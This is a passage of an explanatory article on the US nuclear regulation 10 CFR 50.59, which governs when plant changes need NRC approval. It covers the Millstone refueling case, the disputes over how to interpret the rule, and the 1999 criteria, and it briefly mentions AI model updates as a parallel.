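# Nuclear plant changes without prior approval: 10 CFR 50.59 and its use as a model for AI updates

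## What a US reactor license fixes, and why changes to the plant matter

10 CFR 50.59 is the US federal rule that lets the operator of a licensed nuclear plant decide whether a change to the plant needs the regulator's approval first. The name refers to section 50.59 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the published collection of US agency rules. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the rule in 1962, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and inspection of civilian nuclear plants in 1975. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1999 and in July 2026 proposed two further changes, both of which would let operators decide more on their own, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*.

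The first US reactor licenses ran for up to 40 years, and many plants have since renewed theirs for another 20. Over that time the company that holds the license, known as the licensee, replaces worn valves and motors, finds substitutes for parts whose makers have gone out of business, rewrites operating procedures and installs newer types of instruments. The NRC judged the plant safe based on a particular design, and after some years of these changes the plant no longer quite matches it. The rules therefore have to specify which changes the NRC must review beforehand. Reviewing every change would take far more staff than the NRC has, and plants would wait months for permission to fit a new motor. But if licensees could make any change without review, a series of changes that each looked reasonable could gradually take the plant away from anything the NRC had approved.

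AI developers also keep changing their systems after release, by retraining the model or altering its instructions, tools and safeguards, so safety test results from an earlier version may no longer hold for the one in use. Developers now mostly decide for themselves which updates need new testing or outside review first.

### What the NRC approves

An operating license is a fairly short legal document, and much of what it fixes is written in longer ones. The technical specifications, which the NRC appends to the license, set the plant's binding operating limits. They include the maximum allowed coolant pressure, how many emergency pumps must work before the reactor may run, and how often staff must test those pumps. If a required pump breaks, the operators typically have a set time to repair it before they must shut the reactor down. Because these limits are part of the license, a licensee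 cannot change them without the NRC's approval.

The final safety analysis report (FSAR), a far longer document, describes the plant and sets out the case for its safety. The company submits it when it applies for the license. Under the definitions in *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of 50.59 in the Code of Federal Regulations, the facility "as described" in the FSAR includes the equipment, the performance its design requires, and the calculations that demonstrate it will do its job. A licensee can therefore change the facility, for the purposes of the rule, by reworking one of those calculations without altering any equipment.

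Without updates, an FSAR would soon be useless for evaluating changes, so licensees must revise it periodically to keep the latest information in it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The current Code of Federal Regulations requires power-reactor licensees to file revisions every year or six months after each refueling outage, and never more than 24 months apart. A revision may be up to six months out of date when it is filed. To cover the gap, 50.59 counts a change as part of the FSAR once the licensee has evaluated it, even before the next revision. A licensee therefore compares each new change with the plant as earlier changes have left it, including changes that the NRC never reviewed in advance. The text of the rule does not require anyone to add up the effects of successive small changes.

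The safety case in the FSAR centers on design-basis accidents, which the company must show the plant can withstand. The classic example is a break in the largest coolant pipe. Others include a ruptured steam line and a control rod thrown out of the core. For each, analysts assume that the accident happens, usually add the failure of one piece of safety equipment, and calculate how hot the fuel gets and how much radioactivity escapes. The results have to stay within limits that the NRC accepts. The NRC explained in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that announced the 1999 rewrite, that 50.59 took its structure from this way of licensing, with its list of foreseen events, its safety systems and its calculated consequences. A change is easiest to judge this way when it affects an accident that analysts have already studied.

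### A replaced pump

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can refill the reactor on its own after a pipe breaks. The second pump provides redundancy in case the first fails to start. The accident analysis assumes that a single pump delivers 3,000 gallons a minute, and in tests each pump delivers 3,300. (The figures are invented.) The extra 300 gallons a minute are part of the plant's safety margin, the difference between what the plant can do and what the analysis assumes it can do.

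One pump wears out. Installing an identical one would change nothing in the FSAR, but the manufacturer has discontinued that model, and the closest substitute delivers 3,100 gallons. The plant still meets the flow requirement, but it has lost two thirds of the margin that would have covered a partly clogged strainer or a mistake in the calculation. The new motor may also draw more current from the emergency diesel generator or take a few seconds longer to reach full speed, and the analysis contains assumptions about both. If the licensee later installs the same model in the second position, and both pumps run on the same control software, one programming error could stop them both, which engineers call a common cause failure. The second pump would then provide much less protection than the FSAR suggests.

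The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that some commenters on the 1999 rewrite wanted it to review replacement equipment before use only if the equipment's characteristics differed from those in the final safety analysis report (FSAR). The results of that test would depend on how detailed the FSAR is. A licensee whose FSAR lists a pump's flow but omits its starting time could install a pump that starts more slowly and find no difference from the FSAR.

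### How a license amendment works

When a change needs prior approval, the NRC grants it by amending the license. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 authorizes the NRC to issue reactor licenses, and the agency interprets this as authority to amend them too, according to its staff manual, *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020). Under the manual, a licensee uses the amendment process for any change that needs approval but has no established procedure of its own, because this process is "the most open and well-defined" one available.

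The licensee files an application and its own hazard analysis. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first decide whether the application is fit to review, which generally takes about 30 days. The agency then publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The public has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Process for Submitting/Reviewing Power Uprate Requests*. That document covers requests to run a reactor at higher power, but it describes the process as the same for other amendments. Meanwhile, NRC engineers study the proposal and send the licensee formal questions where they need more information. They record their conclusions in a safety evaluation. A project manager contacts an official from the plant's state, and agency lawyers usually check the package before the NRC issues the amendment.

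The NRC judges a request to amend a license by the same considerations as an initial license, where they apply. *Issuance of amendment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the NRC to be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences, such as permission to release significantly more radioactivity.

How much a hearing request can delay a license amendment depends on whether the NRC finds that the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration." The NRC may find that it does not if operating the plant under the amendment would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The agency told licensees about these three tests in *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments*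 (1983), and the same tests apply today.

Once the NRC finds that a license amendment involves no significant hazards consideration, it may issue the amendment and put it into effect immediately, even while a hearing request is pending. This power comes from section 189a.(2) of the Atomic Energy Act, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) cites in its monthly notice of such amendments. If the NRC finds a significant hazard, it must first offer the chance of a hearing, under the notice rule reproduced on FindLaw, a legal reference site. In an emergency, where delay would shut a plant down or keep it from restarting, the NRC may act without prior notice if it finds no significant hazard.

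People who live near a plant can thus obtain a hearing on an amendment, but the reactor may already be running under the new terms when the hearing is held. Since 1999, a change that adds "more than a minimal" amount of risk has required an amendment under 50.59, but such an increase can fall well short of "significant." The NRC must then review the change before it is made, but any hearing can be held afterward.

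### Why a licensee would rather avoid one

The most obvious reason is time. In May 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put into effect schedules that allow 12 months for most amendments at operating reactors, seven months where a plant adopts certain standard changes to its technical specifications through a streamlined process, and one month for emergency and other urgent requests. Each period runs from the end of the acceptance review until the staff issue the final safety evaluation. The previous general limit was 24 months.

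Requests to amend operating reactors' licenses typically took about nine months, judging from the quarterly counts in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). From July 2025 through June 2026, licensees submitted 456 requests and the NRC completed 355. The number open rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 at the end of June 2026. The nine-month figure is the average number open at the end of each quarter divided by the number completed in the year, which is a crude estimate because the queue was growing. The NRC met nearly all of its 12-month or older limits. It did less well against the dates it had given individual licensees, finishing only 60.5 percent of reviews on time in January through March 2026, although most of the late ones missed the date by a few days.

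Most US reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, and many modifications are possible only while the reactor is shut down for refueling. If approval arrives even a few days after the outage, the licensee may have to wait for the next one. The licensee can sometimes install the equipment before approval, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted this in 1999 but left the risk with the licensee, which must revise the modification or forgo its benefits if the agency denies the request.

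The licensee also pays for the review. The NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from some excluded activities, and it bills licensing work by the hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the standard hourly rate from $318 to $337, mainly because the agency has fewer staff over whom to spread its costs. At the new rate, a review that took 500 staff hours would cost $168,500, not counting the licensee's own engineers and lawyers. Actual bills vary with the circumstances, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023). Fixed caps on the fees apply from October 1, 2026, which should make the cost easier to predict.

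Hearings deter licensees from seeking amendments less than they first appear to. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced reactors, lists contested hearings among the factors that lengthen NRC proceedings, including those for amendments, and attributes many of the longest delays to procedures the Commission could change. However, when an amendment involves no significant hazards consideration, the law already lets the NRC proceed without waiting for the hearing. The licensee still faces the expense of a legal contest and the chance of losing it after altering the plant.

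Licensees still apply often. The 456 requests come to nearly five for each of the 95 reactors that the agency counted as operating in 2026, and some changes, above all those to the technical specifications, require an application. The incentive to avoid applying matters in close cases, such as the pump with the thinner margin, where an engineer employed by the licensee has to judge whether the change needs prior approval. If the engineer decides that it does, the employer faces a delay of several months and a large bill.

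### The bargain in 50.59

The rule lets the licensee make that judgment, subject to conditions. A licensee may make a change without NRC approval if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight written criteria, which concern added risk, new kinds of accident or malfunction, the limits on the barriers that contain radioactivity, and the methods of safety analysis. It must explain its reasons in a written evaluation. It must keep records of plant changes until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. NRC inspectors can examine the full evaluations later, when the new equipment may already have been in service for a year or more.

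## The first rule and its failure at Millstone, 1962 to 1998

The 1962 version of 50.59 set strict criteria for which changes needed approval, and the Atomic Energy Commission revised some of them in 1968. In its 1998 proposal to amend the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC attributed the criteria's "very low threshold" to the limited knowledge of those early years. A licensee could change the plant without prior approval as long as it maintained the level of safety described in the documents supporting its license.

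Under the wording that the NRC finally replaced in 1999, a licensee had to apply for an amendment if a change altered the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question." A change involved such a question if it met any of three tests:

- The probability or the consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction of equipment important to safety, "may be increased" beyond what the safety analysis report had evaluated.
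- The change may create the possibility of an accident or malfunction "of a different type" from any in the report.
- The change reduces the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification."

A licensee had to decide first whether a change was safe, and then whether it might alter the basis on which the NRC had granted the license, so even a safe change could need approval. The name of the test misled some licensees, who reasoned that a change they had found safe could not raise a safety question, so they did not need to ask the NRC about it.

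### Three disputed phrases

Licensees had little official help in interpreting the tests. In 1989 the industry wrote its own guide, *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Safety Evaluations* (NSAC-125), which the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected. The NRC's staff did not set out a full interpretation of their own until 1997. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (SECY-97-035), by Hugh Thompson, then the acting head of the staff, compared the two readings for the agency's commissioners.

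The staff read the "may" in "may be increased" literally, so any doubt about whether a change had raised the probability of an accident, even negligibly, meant that the change involved an unreviewed safety question. An engineer may have no reason to think the substitute pump in the earlier example is less reliable than the old one, but cannot prove without years of operating records that it will not fail slightly more often. On the literal reading, that lack of proof is enough to require an amendment. The staff made an exception only where the new equipment was clearly better and the doubt was about how much better.

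NSAC-125 sorted accidents into classes by expected frequency, from events of moderate frequency to "limiting faults," the rarest and most severe. A plant change counted as increasing an accident's probability if it moved the accident into a more frequent class, or if it had a smaller effect but the upward trend was clearly discernible. If the effect was too small or too uncertain to conclude that the probability had changed, the licensee could treat it as no increase.

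Thompson conceded that the industry's reading was closer to how the government had licensed the plants. Reviewers in the 1960s and 1970s seldom put a number on the probability of an accident and instead used broad groups, such as frequent and infrequent. A negligible increase could not have affected their decision, so under past practice it would not have counted as an unreviewed safety question. The staff nevertheless held that the text of the rule did not allow the industry's reading.

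A similar dispute arose over whether a change increased the consequences of an accident, which for this purpose meant radiation doses. Suppose the FSAR calculates that someone at the plant's boundary would receive 4 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and the NRC's written review accepted anything up to 20 rem. (The figures are invented.) A licensee wants to make a change that would raise the calculated dose to 5 rem. NSAC-125 counted this as no increase, because the dose was still within the limit the NRC had accepted. The NRC staff counted it as an increase, because the calculated dose had risen, and warned that licensees who followed the industry guide on this point could face enforcement action. The staff also objected that the NRC usually judged doses by its own calculation, with its own assumptions, so comparing the licensee's new figure with the NRC's limit would mix two different calculations.

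The disagreement over malfunctions "of a different type" was about whether to look at causes or only at results. Thompson gave the example of a licensee replacing a mechanically linked pressure transmitter with an oil-filled one, which can fail by leaking oil. The staff called such a leak a malfunction of a different type, even if it led to an accident already in the FSAR, because nobody had analyzed that way of failing. An industry guideline on digital equipment limited the search to new failures of whole systems, with effects not considered in the FSAR. NSAC-125 fell somewhere between these positions. Its example was a digital control system that could fail in a different mode from the mechanical one it replaced.

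The rule never defined "margin of safety," and at least three values could be used to measure it. For a pipe, the first is the pressure at which it bursts. The second is the acceptance limit, a lower pressure. The NRC accepts the design on the understanding that the pressure in an accident will stay below this limit. The third is the highest pressure calculated for the accident in the FSAR, which is often lower still. If the margin begins at the calculated pressure, any rise in that pressure reduces it. The staff and NSAC-125 both measured the margin from the acceptance limit instead, so a licensee could let the calculated pressure rise as far as that limit without asking the NRC first. This standard was looser than the one the staff applied to doses.

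However, the NRC had not always written down an acceptance limit. Where it had not, the staff treated the calculated value in the FSAR as the limit, so any change that made that value worse needed prior approval. Two plants with identical pipes could get different answers about whether the same change needed approval, because one NRC reviewer had written a fuller report than another, perhaps 20 years earlier.

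The staff did allow some loss of spare capacity. If a plant could withstand a stronger earthquake than its design required, a licensee could give up part of the extra strength without increasing the probability of an accident for the purposes of the rule. The staff did not extend this allowance to losses that took capacity below the design requirement. One licensee found that a piece of safety equipment could no longer survive debris thrown by the tornado the plant was designed to withstand, and argued that such a hit was extremely unlikely. The staff disagreed because the design called for physical protection, which the equipment no longer had.

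### How practice diverged

Licensees did not have to use NSAC-125, although many did, and each wrote its own procedures for applying the rule. Some did not evaluate replacement parts that were similar but not identical to the originals. Some skipped the evaluation because the NRC had already approved the same modification at another plant.

The largest differences came from the FSARs. At least half of the operating plants had applied for their licenses before the NRC issued a standard format for FSARs. Some FSARs ran to a few volumes and others were many times longer. Some licensees held that 50.59 did not apply to a part that the FSAR did not explicitly discuss, which favored plants with short FSARs. The NRC had encouraged this view with its own inspection procedure, which required an evaluation only if the FSAR described the item being changed and the change affected that description. Thompson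 announced that the staff would drop this position, since a change to an item missing from the FSAR can easily affect one that is in it.

Many licensees also used a quick first check to decide which changes needed an evaluation. NRC inspectors repeatedly found that hasty or incomplete checks had let through changes that should have been evaluated.

Despite these problems, the staff thought the process was generally sound. Thompson reported concerns about only a small share of the situations that licensees evaluated, and inspectors had seen the quality of evaluations improve after NSAC-125 came out. But the case that led the NRC to re-examine the rule involved no evaluation.

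### Refueling at Millstone Unit 1

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, operated three reactors at the Millstone station in Waterford, Connecticut. To refuel a reactor, workers move used fuel under water into a storage pool. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, though less with every hour. The sooner workers move the fuel, and the more of it they move, the more heat the pool's cooling system has to remove.

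The FSAR for Unit 1 described two cases. In a normal refueling, workers would move about a third of the core into the pool after the fuel had cooled in the reactor for 150 hours. The pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat from that fuel. In an "abnormal" or "emergency" case, workers would move the whole core after 250 hours, and cooling the pool would also require the shutdown cooling system, which normally cools the reactor.

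According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), Northeast began unloading the whole core before 250 hours had passed in ten refueling outages between August 1974 and April 1991, and before 150 hours had passed in seven of those. In one further outage it unloaded part of the core too early. During most of these outages the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's heat exchangers were designed to remove. Operators connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool to make up the difference, and from 1980 to 1991 they did so without a written procedure. The company never evaluated the early unloading under 50.59.

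The pool stayed below its temperature limit of 150 degrees Fahrenheit throughout, because the two cooling systems together always had enough capacity. The NRC said in a press release that the violations had no safety significance, but it wrote in its formal notice that the pool could have exceeded its limit and that running the two systems together without procedures made them potentially less reliable.

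The violation at Millstone was to start unloading fuel before it had cooled for the time assumed in the FSAR, without analyzing whether the pool could take the heat. People often describe the violation as the unloading of the whole core, which was the complaint in 1995, but the NRC concluded in its final decision of May 1999 that this practice had broken no rule. The words "abnormal" and "emergency" suggested that it would be rare, but the NRC could not read them as a promise to limit how often the company did it. The company had also told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting in June 1988. Emptying the reactor can reduce some risks during an outage, and the agency encouraged plants to do it.

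### What the NRC missed

The NRC had several chances to discover this. One came eight days after the June 1988 meeting, when the company applied for a license amendment to store more fuel in the pool. It supported the application with calculations for the two cases in the FSAR and did not mention that it usually unloaded the fuel sooner. Nobody at the company who prepared or checked the application asked whether the calculations matched what the plant did, and the NRC did not discover the mismatch.

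In June 1992 someone raised the question of early unloading. In October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that the pool might have been unable to stay below its temperature limit, but it described the problem as hypothetical and left out the dates of at least seven outages in which it had actually happened. The NRC recorded a minor violation in April 1994, without a formal citation, and its investigators opened an inquiry the following month. The NRC later acknowledged that it would have acted more severely had it known the extent of the practice.

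In July 1995 the company applied for an amendment that would let it unload the whole core as a normal part of refueling. George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, and the citizens' group We the People petitioned the NRC on August 21 to refuse the amendment. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) summarized their allegations that the company had knowingly run Unit 1 in violation of its license for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments with false statements. In December the NRC (1995) informed the company that the petitioners also wanted the reactor shut down.

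The NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant on November 8 and granted the amendment the next day. The NRC (1995) announced that the company could unload the whole core routinely, provided it followed new safeguards. On October 16, 24 days before the amendment was granted, the agency had appointed a board to consider a request for a hearing.

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, examined why it had not acted earlier, and Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson reported his findings in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut (NRC, 1995). Regional staff had known that Millstone unloaded the whole core, but said they had not known that this differed from the normal case in the FSAR. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to examine the refueling practice. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had conspired with the company to hide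 the practice. Jackson wrote that the agency should have paid attention sooner, and she ordered a review of the rule under which licensees change their plants without approval.

### The shutdown and the fine

The refueling complaint led the NRC to look at the rest of the station. In December 1995 it required the company to explain under oath how it would run Unit 1 in accordance with its license, its FSAR and 50.59. By the end of 1996, inspectors had found failures at all three units. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) lists, among many others, a missing half-inch hole in the return piping of the Unit 1 storage pool, which would have stopped water from siphoning out. The company modified the pool's racks in 1978 and 1988 without putting the requirement for the hole into its work instructions, and it noticed the omission only in August 1995. At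 Unit 3, the NRC found that the company had failed to test equipment that the plant would need if it lost all its normal electricity.

All three reactors stayed shut for about two years. The NRC placed the station on its Watch List of troubled plants and refused to allow a restart until the company had shown that its new programs worked. An August 1996 order required an independent organization to check the corrections to the plant's design, and an October order required a plan to protect employees who raised safety concerns. Units 2 and 3 eventually restarted, but Unit 1 never did.

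On December 10, 1997, the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest up to then (NRC, 1997). The fine consisted of $500,000 for poor engineering, $1 million for failing to correct known problems, $500,000 for breaches of the technical specifications and $100,000 for failures in quality assurance. The engineering part covered design changes made without adequate safety evaluations and the failure to keep the FSAR up to date. Northeast Utilities said it would pay, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1998).

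The NRC did not separately fine the company for unloading fuel early, the practice that had started the affair. When it cited the company for this in 1999, the NRC found "careless disregard" of its requirements, but most of the violations were more than five years old and past the legal time limit for a penalty. The NRC would have waived the fine anyway, because the company had already paid a fine for the same underlying failings, kept its reactors shut and replaced almost all of its management.

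### Questions for every plant

The NRC had fined Millstone's utility $650,000 in May 1997 over similar findings at its Haddam Neck plant, and it also carried out a special inspection at Maine Yankee. In October 1996 the agency asked all power-reactor licensees to explain how they kept their plants and procedures consistent with their design records. The same month it revised its enforcement policy to set penalties for departures from the FSAR.

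A task group that the NRC set up after Millstone found that some licensees and some NRC staff did not clearly understand what a plant's design basis was, and that both groups had trouble finding the documents that recorded it. Some FSARs lacked information they should have contained. The NRC had also relied on information in documents that no rule controlled, so a licensee could later depart from them without any review.

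As inspectors compared more plants with their FSARs, they found more mismatches, and the staff had to decide when an old mismatch became a change under 50.59. Thompson proposed giving the licensee until the first suitable opportunity, such as the next outage that was long enough, to restore the plant to match its FSAR. If the licensee missed that opportunity, the staff would treat the mismatch as a "de facto change" that needed an evaluation. A plant found to be running with an unreviewed safety question could normally keep running if its equipment still worked and the licensee applied for an amendment within days. Once shut down, the plant could not restart without a repair or the NRC's approval.

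### The staff papers of 1997

Thompson attributed most of the problems with 50.59 to unclear wording, which licensees and inspectors had interpreted differently. The staff proposed to publish guidance based on the literal reading. They also admitted that this reading ignored how much a change mattered for safety, and suggested that the Commission might amend the rule to allow negligible increases without prior approval.

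The draft guidance went out for comment in May 1997 and drew 46 letters, 33 of them from individual utilities. Callan (1997), in *Integration and Evaluation of Results from Recent Lessons-Learned Reviews*, told the commissioners that commenters argued almost any change could now count as an unreviewed safety question. They also predicted that the extra applications would take engineers away from more important work and discourage licensees from improving their plants. The first objection was overstated, because the staff still let licensees use spare capacity above the design requirement. But the commenters had a good case on probability, because the literal reading required a licensee to prove that it had not increased at all.

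Callan, who had become the head of the staff, described five options. Under one, the NRC would have listed the plant features that licensees could not alter without permission, instead of giving them criteria for judging each change. The staff saw that such a list would be hard to draw up, and that a licensee might make a large change to something not on it without any review. They preferred to amend 50.59 soon, so that it tolerated some increase in probability and consequences, and to bring calculated risk into the NRC's rules more gradually.

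The Commission proposed the amendment in October 1998. It agreed with the staff that the existing wording did not permit even a small increase, and with the industry that the wording should change. But it also warned in the proposal that a high threshold could let safety margins erode without review, "particularly from the cumulative effect of more than one change."

### Where the fault lay

The main remedy was new criteria, but Millstone is weak evidence that the old ones were to blame. The company never evaluated its early unloading under 50.59, so a looser or clearer threshold than "may be increased" would have made no difference. Disagreement over that wording was a separate problem. It had led to disputed inspection findings, and it became urgent because Millstone drew attention to the rule.

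Out-of-date FSARs explain more of the rule's failure, but they do not explain the refueling. The Unit 1 FSAR stated the cooling times in hours, and anyone who compared them with the refueling schedule would have seen the difference. In other cases, outdated FSARs were a serious weakness, because when a licensee modified its plant to meet a new requirement and left the modification out of the FSAR, later changes to that equipment could fall outside 50.59 altogether. The NRC was partly responsible because, as Thompson acknowledged, it had not properly enforced its requirement that licensees update their FSARs.

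Inspection failed more plainly. NRC staff knew for years that Millstone unloaded the whole core, but they did not check the practice against the FSAR. The rule also made this kind of failure hard to find. It required licensees to keep their written evaluations, but not to record why they had decided that a change did not need one, so an inspector reading Millstone's files would have found nothing about refueling to question.

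Still, the rule made the licensee primarily responsible, and the largest part of the fine was for problems that Northeast knew about and had not fixed. Its auditors found weaknesses that managers were slow to address. Internal reports from 1991 onward described a lack of trust between managers and staff. The NRC noted in 1997 that it had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised safety concerns. Some of those concerns were about the plant's design.

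## The 1999 rule: how a plant decides whether it needs approval

The NRC received comments on its October 1998 proposal from 60 organizations and individuals, including 35 utilities with power reactors. Forty of the commenters endorsed the views of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, which had already written NEI 96-07, a guide to the old rule. A few thought the NRC should endorse that guide and leave the rule unchanged. The NRC published the final rule on October 4, 1999, but the rule would not take effect until 90 days after the NRC issued guidance on applying it.

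NEI rewrote its guide to fit the new rule. In November 2000, the NRC endorsed the new version, NEI 96-07 Revision 1, in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, usually called Regulatory Guide 1.187. The NRC accepted NEI's text as one way to comply, but a licensee may use another method, which the NRC judges case by case. The NRC also warned that a licensee must check that any NEI example fits its own plant before relying on it.

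### What the rule decides

The NRC deleted the term "unreviewed safety question" to avoid confusion between deciding whether a change is safe and deciding whether the NRC must approve it. The new rule's criteria determine only who reviews a change. They identify changes that might affect the basis on which the NRC licensed the plant, so that the agency can confirm they are safe before the licensee makes them.

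A change can therefore need approval even if it makes the plant safer. For instance, a licensee must apply for an amendment to lower the maximum design pressure of its containment building, because the NRC considers any change to such a limit fundamental enough to review. A change that meets none of the criteria may still be unsafe or illegal. The licensee must also comply with every other regulation and design code that applies to the equipment. At most plants, the technical specifications also require a group of the licensee's own staff to review modifications that affect safety, whether or not the FSAR describes the equipment.

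### Which changes need an evaluation

The licensee first checks whether another regulation already governs the change. Emergency plans, quality assurance programs and the methods for analyzing a loss of coolant each have their own rules for changes, and a 50.59 evaluation would duplicate them. Maintenance also has its own rule, under which the licensee assesses the risk of taking equipment out of service. The NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), gives a simple test for maintenance, which is whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterward. A temporary alteration that supports maintenance also comes under 50.59 if the licensee expects to leave it in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

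In comments on a draft of NEI's guide, the NRC's reviewers worried that licensees would apply the word "maintenance" too broadly. They objected that a licensee might connect new equipment to an emergency electrical supply and call it maintenance on the supply, or load a new type of fuel and call it maintenance on the core. Pietrangelo (1999), NEI's director of licensing, replied with a revised draft that ruled out both uses of the word.

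At this stage, the licensee also checks whether the change requires different technical specifications. If it does, the change needs an amendment regardless of the criteria, so the licensee can skip them.

The rule covers the equipment and calculations in the FSAR. It also covers procedures, including the operator actions assumed in the safety analysis and the time allowed for them, and tests that would run equipment outside the conditions in the FSAR. A change to a part that the FSAR never mentions can still fall under the rule. The NRC gave the example of pump bearings. The FSAR may not mention them, but it describes what the pump must do, so a licensee that fits different bearings has to find out whether they affect the pump. Under the practice that Thompson criticized in 1997, the licensee could have stopped once it found no mention of bearings. The inspectors' guidance warns that searching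 the FSAR for a part's name can miss such indirect effects.

The licensee then screens the change. The 1998 proposal had counted every addition to the plant as a change, and many commenters objected that even a trivial addition would need a full evaluation. The NRC responded by narrowing the definition. In the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, a "change" is a modification, addition or removal that affects one of three things:

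- a design function, meaning something the plant's design relies on the equipment to do
- the way the plant performs or controls that function
- an evaluation showing that the plant will perform its intended functions

The word "affects" covers improvements as well as harm, but under the guidance, licensees can screen out any change whose effects are neutral or beneficial, because such a change could not meet a criterion about added risk. An effect is adverse if it reduces the equipment's capability, performance or reliability, or takes the plant outside the existing safety analysis. In its draft, NEI also told engineers to ask whether a change reduces redundancy. An engineer who cannot rule out an adverse effect has to send the change on for evaluation.

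Screening considerably reduces paperwork, but it leaves the same gap in the record as the old rule did. The NRC confirmed in 1999 that plants do not have to keep written evaluations of changes they screen out. Plants also do not have to include those changes in their periodic reports to the NRC.

### The eight criteria

A change that reaches the evaluation stage needs a license amendment if it would do any of the following:

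1. Make an accident in the FSAR more than minimally more frequent.
2. Make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction.
3. Increase the radiation dose from an accident in the FSAR more than minimally.
4. Increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction in the FSAR more than minimally.
5. Create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the FSAR.
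6. Create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a different result from any in the FSAR.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit, as given in the FSAR, for a barrier that contains radioactivity.
8. Depart from a method of evaluation that the FSAR uses in its safety analyses or to establish the plant's design.

Each criterion stands alone. A licensee cannot argue that a lower dose makes up for a more frequent accident.

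As Thompson had conceded in 1997, the original reviewers had judged accident frequency only in broad classes. They had also usually assumed that equipment would fail, without estimating how often. The criteria on frequency and malfunction therefore allow increases too small to have changed those reviewers' conclusions. Under the old wording, "may be increased," a licensee also had to show that the probability had not risen. It now needs approval only if there is some reason to conclude that the probability has risen.

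Similarly, the NRC allowed small increases in dose because it had set the dose limits conservatively. It wrote separate criteria for accidents and malfunctions because they can raise doses in different ways. A leaking waste tank releases radioactivity directly, while a safety system that starts too late can worsen an accident already under way. Both criteria cover doses to the public and to people on site, including control room operators.

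A new type of accident requires approval because the NRC licensed the plant against a list of foreseen accidents that does not include it. The agency meant accidents likely and serious enough that the FSAR would have analyzed them if they had been possible at the time. A sequence that requires several unrelated failures does not qualify. A new cause of an accident already on the list does not qualify either, but the licensee must count it when judging how frequent that accident has become.

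Adding a small high-pressure pipe next to a large one creates no new type of accident if the FSAR has already analyzed a break in the large pipe. NEI's guide summed up the test as whether an accident in the FSAR "bounded" the new one, meaning that the FSAR accident's effects were at least as severe. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2016), a draft revision of the regulatory guide, warned that this summary could mislead because the analyzed accident also has to be related to the new one. If the new accident would affect the plant in a way that no existing analysis covers, it needs its own analysis, even if its effects would be mild.

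For malfunctions, the NRC replaced "of a different type" with "with a different result." This largely settled the earlier dispute over the oil-filled pressure transmitter. An oil leak is a new way for the transmitter to fail, but it does not meet this criterion if the plant ends up in a condition the FSAR has already analyzed. Some commenters argued that a new way of failing should need review only if the FSAR had not already considered its effects. The NRC answered that a new way of failing could still make a malfunction more likely, which is a separate criterion.

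#### Limits on the barriers

The criterion on barriers replaced the old test of whether a change reduced the "margin of safety." A plant has margins at many levels, from the allowance for instrument drift to the margin built into the NRC's own limits. The Commission decided that only some of them needed its protection but had difficulty specifying which. It considered controlling every input to the safety analyses behind the technical specifications, but rejected this because it would have given those inputs the force of technical specifications. It also considered dropping the test and relying on the other criteria.

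NEI proposed protecting the limits on the physical barriers between the fuel and the environment. In a power reactor, these are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. NRC staff feared that this would neglect the systems that keep the barriers intact, such as emergency cooling. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, proposed a test based on the minimum capability each of those systems needed. But that test would have required establishing the minimum for every system, so the Commission chose NEI's barrier limits and required licensees to trace how changes in supporting systems affect the barriers.

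The calculated pressure inside the containment during an accident can therefore rise as far as the design limit without approval, as long as the change meets no other criterion for requiring approval. Exceeding the limit by any amount requires approval. NEI had argued that a "minimal" allowance made little sense here, since the limits already included a conservative margin and plants routinely ran close to them.

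The NRC's reviewers and NEI still disagreed about which numbers were limits. The reviewers wanted NEI to list fuel burn-up, which measures how much energy the fuel has produced, and containment temperature. Pietrangelo replied that burn-up matters because it raises the gas pressure inside a fuel rod, so the limit to protect is the gas pressure. He likewise treated containment temperature as secondary to containment pressure.

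#### Methods of evaluation

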